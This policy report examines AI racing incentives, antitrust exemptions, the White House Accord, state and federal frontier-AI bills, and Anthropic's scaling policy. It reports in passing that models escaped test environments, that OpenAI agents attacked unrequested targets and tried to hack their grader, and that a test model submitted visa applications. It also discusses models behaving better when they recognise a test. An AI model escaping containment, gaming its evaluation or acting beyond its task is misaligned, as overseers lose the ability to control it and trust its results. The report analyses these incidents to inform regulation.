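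The case was still at an early stage on October 3, and no court had certified a class, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Even if the plaintiffs eventually lose, their suit supports Felstead's point about fear, because the labs had to hire lawyers to defend the idea of slowing down soon after they endorsed it.

### Whether labs need an exemption

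In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they do offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is suspicious too. Three days after Amodei's essay, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior American official was more cautious that week, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the request for an exemption "moat-digging".

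Ferguson's objection is stronger against some plans than others. If the leading labs slowed down and nobody else had to, they would weaken their own position by giving smaller companies a chance to catch up. But if the leaders also wrote safety rules that newcomers could not afford to meet, an exemption could protect the leaders from both their rivals and the antitrust authorities.

Some lawyers think the labs don't need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want to do. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

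Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) take a similar view. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance, such as prompt business review letters. Some thought existing law was enough. One of these suggested working through a standards organization, and another preferred direct regulation because the big developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. Only one quoted contributor seemed open to an exemption.

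Another contributor wanted guidance because they were worried that if existing law lets judges excuse a loss of competition for making people safer, judges may start excusing it for other social goals too. This contributor thought the 1978 engineers' decision arguably rules out such trade-offs. If so, the experts who trust existing law are right about incident reports and joint testing but too optimistic about an agreed slowdown.

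The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Labs can probably share incidents and test each other's models under current law, and OpenAI has evidently been talking to its rivals without an exemption. Felstead's case is much stronger for a binding pause, which no business review letter could protect from a suit like *Buist*. He notes that Congress could avoid the problem by ordering labs to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Labs obeying that law would not be conspiring with each other, so they would need no permission to agree, though Congress would have to set the thresholds itself or appoint someone to do it.

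### What permission would change

An antitrust exemption would remove a legal obstacle to safety agreements between AI companies. The Anthropic Institute, a part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society, wrote in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If Anthropic means this, and enough of its rivals feel the same way, the law may be preventing an agreement they all want.

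Permission would also let the labs enforce their agreement in court. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a lab that made one today could not sue its partner for breaking it. With an exemption, the two labs in the example could sign a contract that includes a penalty for skipping tests.

An antitrust exemption would allow labs to sign a safety contract but would not oblige them to. A lab that expected to win the race might prefer to keep racing, and the labs that signed could lose business to it. Those labs would also need a way to detect cheating, especially in models that a lab uses only internally. The exemption would let them hire inspectors together, but it would not force any lab to let the inspectors in.

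## The case for voluntary commitments brokered by government

Under an antitrust exemption, the labs would still have to negotiate with each other and persuade any company that preferred to keep racing. A government can help by summoning the chief executives at short notice and having them all make the same promise in public on the same day, so that none has to go first. If the promises work well, it can later write them into law.

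The case is strongest if the labs fear a shared disaster and mainly lack trust in each other. In the version of the two-lab example with shared danger, each lab does best by matching its rival. If Lab A thinks Lab B will test with probability p, Lab A gets 1 + 9p on average by testing and 3 + 6p by skipping, so it should test if p is more than two-thirds. If each lab thinks the other is equally likely to test or skip, both skip. Public promises that raised both estimates to three-quarters would lead both labs to test, even with no penalty for breaking the promises.

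This gets harder with more labs. Suppose there are six, and if any one skips its tests, the other five will regret testing. Each lab must then be two-thirds sure that all five rivals will test, so if they decide independently, it must be about 92 percent sure of each one. A promise that leaves out one large lab may do little to reassure the others, so it matters who can get everyone to sign.

In the original table, a company gains 2 more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so a promise makes no difference unless the company loses something by breaking it. A company that breaks a public promise can lose customers and staff. The FTC can also sue a company that deceives consumers, and shareholders can sue one that misleads investors, though both kinds of lawsuit are easier to win when the promise is specific.

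Officials can also punish a company informally. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government needed no new law to apply this pressure. But it was punishing Anthropic for being too restrictive, so such pressure improves safety only when officials use it for that purpose.

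Government involvement eases the antitrust problem without removing it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Labs that promise the White House that they will hire auditors run little risk, since auditing does not limit output, but their customers could still sue if they promised to slow down.

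### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

All five main American frontier labs signed, including xAI, the only one missing from the employees' letter in July. This is probably the best evidence of what a president can add. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

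The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026):

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
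2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement closely resembles how large companies check their financial accounts. Because it covers training as well as deployment, it could catch a dangerous model before any customer uses it. The language about hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments.

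The signatories will also meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. The text leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord contains no penalties, creates no new legal duties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had asked for a slowdown, signed the accord but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

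Even as a measure against racing on safety, the accord has two weaknesses. Each company writes its own controls, so a lab with lax controls could pass an audit that checks only whether those controls work. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so the accord does little to reduce rivals' mistrust unless the company publishes the findings. The regular meetings could fix both problems if the companies used them to agree on common controls and exchange audit results.

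### What the signatories have done since

The accord originally had no deadlines and nobody to supervise it. On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Ferguson, the FTC chairman (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). By mid-October, the task force had told the labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

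The task force and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

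The dates make the accord easier to enforce through publicity, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31 and release several models before the first audit report. Because each company sets its own standards, it could also meet the January deadline with weak ones.

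None of the deadlines had arrived by December 6, so it is too early to judge compliance. Some of the promises will require little change from some signatories. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee for safety and security since 2024. For such a company, the main benefit of the accord is some assurance that its rivals will have to do the same.

At the December meeting, the task force and the companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, and repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A standing forum makes such conversations easier, and companies that meet every few weeks may find it harder to mislead each other.

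### Three other sets of promises

The Biden administration tried the same method in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do, to help people find and report flaws, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, to study AI's risks to society, and to use AI on important social problems. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in 2024, for a total of 16.

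The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same ground. Within three months, President Biden had turned one promise into a rule by signing the October 2023 executive order on sharing safety test results. But Congress had not put the rule into law, so the next president could undo it in a day. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the companies were again bound only by their promises.

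Trump's executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary scheme, under which companies can give national security agencies access to their most capable models for cyber operations up to 30 days before release. The government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). One advantage over the accord is that the people examining the model do not work for the company that made it. But a lab in a close race might lose weeks by taking part fully, while a rival could release immediately.

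Government examiners may have their own conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department's AI safety center, CAISI, is supposed to be independent, but in the fall of 2026 the administration asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the center found a serious problem in a model that the president wanted released, its staff might be under pressure to play it down.

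The fourth arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the United States did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because Google and Meta did not sign, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot count on their main American competitors to follow the same terms.

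| | Who takes part | Main promises | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 commitments** | 16 companies | Testing before release, security, public reports | No designated body | Bad publicity |
| **June 2026 framework** | Companies that choose to | Early access for government | National security agencies | None set; government cannot block a release |
| **White House Accord** | Six companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | An auditor each company hires, and its own board | None set; Trump calls it "morally binding" |
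| **Paris Call** | Six countries, ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts | Outside testers, where used | No known penalty |

The FTC, investors or an angry president might still act against a lab that breaks a commitment. But a lab deciding whether to skip a test cannot predict that any of them will, and it benefits from skipping the test immediately.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

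The 2023 commitments have the longest record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for conduct each company had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only slightly more than half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This gap is troubling because theft can wipe out a lead.

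The scores measure disclosure, however, and a company may have good security that it does not make public. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. If rivals cannot see that a company is keeping its promise either, the promise gives them little reason to keep theirs. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

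The study also cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. OpenAI might have scored nearly as well without making any, since it was already testing its models and publishing reports on them. But the commitments had some visible effects. The companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which later arranged for its members to share safety information.

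Two episodes from 2025 suggest that companies may be late in keeping a promise when it conflicts with a release or a busy schedule. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental, but people were already using the model. xAI, which had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, said it would finish its safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August. Neither company faced any obvious penalty. xAI's record is a reason to watch what it does by December 31.

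### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also make a promise alone. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. If a model became too dangerous for the existing safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release until it had adequate ones. The pledge did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

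At first, the policy seemed to set an example that other companies would follow. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. California law has since required large developers to publish such frameworks.

The exceptions grew as competition increased. In 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without comparable protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in 2025. Such an exception is reasonable for either company alone, but if every lab has one, a single careless lab can lead all the others to relax their safeguards.

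Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went much further and dropped the general pledge to pause. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. In return, Anthropic promised more openness, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

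The new condition rarely applies in a race as close as the current one, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A skeptic can fairly say that the company kept its pledge while that required little sacrifice and rewrote it when it might have required more. Anthropic can answer that a pause no other company joins doesn't make the world much safer, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. Its later decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks shows that it will still accept some delay voluntarily, though six weeks is much less than an open-ended pause.

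Anthropic's retreat strengthens the case for government-brokered commitments. A lab that will not stop alone may be willing to stop if the others do. A government could ask each lab privately what it would accept and from which rivals, and announce the terms only once enough labs had agreed, so that no lab risked slowing down alone. The labs would still need legal permission for such a deal and a way to check each other's unreleased models. They would also need a government that wanted them to slow down, and the Trump administration has so far asked them only for audits.

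## The case for compulsory testing and shared safety standards

Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause because it expected less careful developers to keep going if it stopped. A law that binds every lab removes much of that worry. In the two-lab example, an enforced law would get both labs to test without either having to trust the other. Testing still takes time and money, but a lab's rivals have to spend them too, so a company no longer falls behind for being careful.

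A shared minimum standard also helps managers who already want to be careful. A chief executive who holds back a model for six weeks has to explain the lost revenue to investors, who may ask why a competitor did not wait. Investors would have no reason to ask this if the standard made the competitor wait too.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) predicts that without uniform standards there will be a "race to the bottom", in which some companies cut corners and everyone else suffers the consequences. It adds that a voluntary code is only as effective as its least compliant participant. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) used similar reasoning to argue that the law should require independent monitors inside every lab.

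### Publishing, testing and refusing release

A lab required only to publish what it does about safety could comply by truthfully reporting that it had tested very little. A duty to test makes the lab look for dangers, or let someone else look, but the lab could still release a model after finding a serious danger. To prevent that, an official needs the power to refuse release.

So far, American law on frontier AI mostly requires companies to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that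 a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

SB 53 does not specify the tests or the results that would make a model too dangerous to release. A lab has to run only the tests it promises in its own framework. This gives a lab in a close race a reason to promise little and keep its framework vague, because skipping a promised test breaks the law. Publicity is the main check on this, since critics can compare the frameworks and a company that makes a material change to its own must publish a justification within 30 days.

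New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the California law. Illinois's SB 315 does too, but it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied but doesn't judge whether its model is safe enough to sell. None of the three laws lets the state block a release, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

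California has considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The committee's version of SB 53 required annual audits, but only from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits, and late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

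The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). American labs that sell in Europe must comply, and Americans benefit too if the labs sell the same models at home. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission may discover a danger only after the model is on sale.

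Two bills pending in Congress would add to the government's powers over the release of AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it, though Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

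| | Status in December 2026 | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | In force | The lab, under its own framework | Nobody |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Starts January 1, 2027 | The lab, under its own framework | Nobody |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | The lab, plus a yearly independent auditor | Nobody |
| **EU AI Act** | Commission's powers began August 2, 2026 | The lab; the Commission can also evaluate | The Commission, by restricting sale |
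| **FRONTIER Act (July version)** | Proposed | The lab and a yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| **MONITOR Act** | Proposed | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval |

Supporters of the state laws have a good reason for starting with publication. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) says governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

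In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic supported transparency laws for the same reason, but that Claude Mythos has since made the risks clear enough to justify binding ones. He wants officials to treat frontier models like airplanes and to block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Publication, like a public promise, does little to reduce racing when a rival profits from skipping tests whatever other companies do.

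### How the details change the incentive to race

Shared safety standards reduce racing only among the companies they apply to. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures continually. These thresholds spare small firms, but a challenger with $4 billion in revenue could race for the lead without having to satisfy a verifier, while its larger rivals would have to.

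A fixed threshold based on computing power covers less of the danger each year, because better training methods let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less computing power. The July bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds, which would help small firms, but the thresholds would need to fall if smaller models became dangerous.

The choice of dangers to test for matters because a lab short of time will neglect whatever the law leaves out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lets a company disregard dangerous information from its model if the public can easily find it elsewhere, but other AI models don't count as a source. This exclusion is useful because it stops a lab from dismissing a danger on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already offers the same help. The exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies have the opposite effect.

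A lab knows its own model best but also has the most to gain if the model passes a test. An outside auditor has less at stake, but a lab that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The July FRONTIER bill would address this by making verifiers depend on the government for their licenses. Verifiers could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

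Government could also do the testing itself. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government examiners would not need fees from the labs, but they would need funding and expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, for doing so little to establish its regulator. Under a weak regulator, labs could appear to meet a shared minimum standard while still skipping work the regulator had no time to check.

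How a pass is defined may matter more than who the examiner is. FRONTIER's verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that standard, a more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass, which favors the company with the most capable model. Verifiers would also have to weigh, say, a faster cure for a disease against a small chance of an epidemic, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely. A fixed limit, such as a ban on models that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, leaves less room for disagreement but needs frequent updating.

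The two bills differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under FRONTIER's July version, a model stays on sale unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and if the company asks for a hearing, the secretary must justify the order. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until it gets approval. A lab that expects ambiguous results therefore gains from releasing quickly under FRONTIER, and from producing better safety evidence under MONITOR. This makes licensing the stronger remedy for racing on safety.

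It also gives officials more opportunity to abuse their power. The administration that ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models could have held up the company's license instead. FRONTIER limits this danger by sending every order to Congress and letting companies challenge orders in court. But a lab that ignored an order for 45 days could still owe $450 million for a single continuing violation, at up to $10 million a day.

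Finally, how the length of the review is set affects what labs gain by preparing for it. If every model must wait 60 days, the lab that finishes its model first still releases first, and preparation saves no time. If the review ends when the lab has answered the examiners' questions, a lab that did its safety work early can release sooner. The examiners would then need protection from pressure to stop asking questions.

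### Who writes the standards

Someone has to turn "adequate precautions" into instructions that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. Under the state laws, each company does this for itself. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the new regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks. In Europe, independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 with advice from companies and others. Until formal standards are ready, developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

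Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to let government, not the companies, set binding standards. But the companies know most about their models, and government may struggle to keep up. Brookings suggests a compromise in which companies and civil society groups draft the standards and government supervises. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An industry-led group that works to prevent blackouts has a similar relationship with the federal energy regulator.

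A standard can gain legal force in several ways. An agency can adopt it as a rule, or a legislature can write it into a statute. Courts can also use it as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would do, as they do with professional standards for doctors. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a lab's framework commits it to follow one of these, the lab breaks the law by ignoring it.

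The leading firms have a strong reason to influence what counts as best practice. A standard based on OpenAI's existing tests would cost OpenAI almost nothing. Even a neutral standard costs small companies a larger share of their revenue, because much of the cost of testing is fixed. A testing program that costs $50 million a year would take 10 percent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.25 percent from one that earns $20 billion. If the smaller company drops out, the leaders face less competition, even if the standard doesn't improve safety.

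Leading firms can also push for standards that are too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the theory that safety-minded leaders want heavy rules to crush newcomers, although a company could favor light rules for itself and still resist a rival's preferred standard.

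Governments can reduce both problems by giving small companies and outside experts a vote, publishing drafts for comment, and running shared test facilities that charge fees based on revenue. Exempting small companies is simpler, but an exemption based on revenue would also cover a company with billions from investors and no product to sell yet. Governments would have to watch such companies closely, since they could reach the frontier before they earned enough for the rules to apply.

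### Racing above the floor

If every lab must run the same safety tests, no lab can get ahead by skipping them, but labs can still race in other ways. A lab that spends five months training a model and one month testing it can still get ahead by cutting training to four months. It can also start on its next model while examiners test the last one, so a release test delays sales more than research.

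A lab may also do only the legal minimum and drop other safety work, such as research that would help only with later models. Brookings proposes rewarding companies that exceed the minimum. For instance, government could buy only from companies that meet a higher standard, or publish grades that customers can compare. These rewards help if customers care about safety, and they give a lab some return on work that would otherwise only slow it down. Regulators can also raise the minimum as the best labs improve, though a lab that expects this may keep its best methods secret to avoid a stricter standard.

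A subtler way around the rule is to train to the test. Regulators want a model to refuse dangerous requests as reliably outside the test as during it, but a lab that knows the questions may fix only those, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward. Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness by installing software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution mainly while they were running. Examiners can respond by keeping questions secret, changing them often, and studying the model's training and internal workings as well as its answers. These measures take time and access, so a cheap, quick and predictable test makes a poor minimum standard.

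Reviews can create another race if examiners are scarce. Suppose one team reviews models in the order they arrive and takes six weeks for each. Lab A submits its model on Monday and Lab B on Tuesday. A can release after six weeks, while B must wait nearly twelve, so a one-day lead becomes six weeks. Both labs have a reason to submit unfinished models to hold a place in line. A second team would solve the problem in this example. If examiners remain scarce, the regulator could accept applications only on fixed dates and review them in parallel, or reject any application without complete safety evidence.

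### Models that customers never use

A release test may come too late, because labs use their models internally before selling them. Suppose two labs finish equally capable models on the same day and face a two-month review. Lab A leaves its model idle during the review, while Lab B uses its model to double the pace of its AI research. By the end, Lab B has done four months' worth of research to Lab A's two without breaking any rule, so Lab A will not leave its model idle next time. A six-month review would give Lab B a six-month advantage, so longer reviews make internal use more valuable.

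SB 53 leaves much of this gap open. A company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so it can use a new model internally for months before it has to publish a transparency report. But it must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. Illinois has adopted a similar requirement, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

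One frontier company usually leads another by about three months. The California summaries are also confidential, because the late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure. Secrecy protects technical information that a rival could copy, but it also keeps the reports from reassuring rivals. The state could keep the details private and publish only whether each lab had met its own limits on internal use.

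A model can also do harm before anyone outside the lab has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the agents' escape from a test environment would probably not qualify on that ground. The July FRONTIER bill would drop the injury requirement. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and let the commerce secretary suspend that use in an emergency. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models.

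An emergency order does not guarantee that anyone tests the model first. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups want more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. The proposed SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs to do this. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to Rep. George Whitesides.

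A law that requires testing before internal use must define when that use begins, because there is no launch date. Engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and banning all such use would make it impossible to build or study a model. SB 53 requires a company's framework to address the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but leaves the company to interpret that phrase. A stricter law could require a test before a model is allowed to change the lab's own code, or before it uses more than a set amount of computing power for research. Evaluators working in the lab could see when a model reached such a threshold. An examiner who arrives shortly before release might find that the model had already helped to build its successor.

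## The case for legal limits on the speed of development

Compulsory tests address racing by cutting safety work, but only a limit on pace directly affects how fast labs develop models. Suppose the two labs in the example are deciding whether to spend three extra months on each new model, with the same profits as before. Both would hurry, just as both skipped their tests. A law that made both take the three months would get them the better result without either falling behind the other.

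Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that no company should have to decide the pace of AI development alone. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-funded labs "in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote the same week that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. A federal limit on the speed of development would give OpenAI what it asked for, but Anthropic only part of what it asked for, because Congress cannot bind labs in China.

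### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for slowing down later, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair answer to Amodei, who runs one of the companies, but a weaker one to a researcher at Google, who cannot stop Google and whose resignation would barely slow it.

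By September, Amodei wanted to slow down at once, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI has improved much faster since about the summer, because it now helps to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that escaped in July attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

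His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

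Like Musk, Altman and Hassabis, Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, as Parekh recounts in *AI* (2026). Agreeing committed an executive to little, since Amodei had not yet said how much slower he wanted the labs to go.

He became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

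1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and can block a release or further training.
3. Evaluators work inside the labs.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
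5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up.

The waiting period and the capability thresholds are the parts that would limit speed. It is not yet clear how hard Anthropic will push for them. In October, only six weeks before the essay, the company was circulating a draft bill that Hashim criticized as weak.

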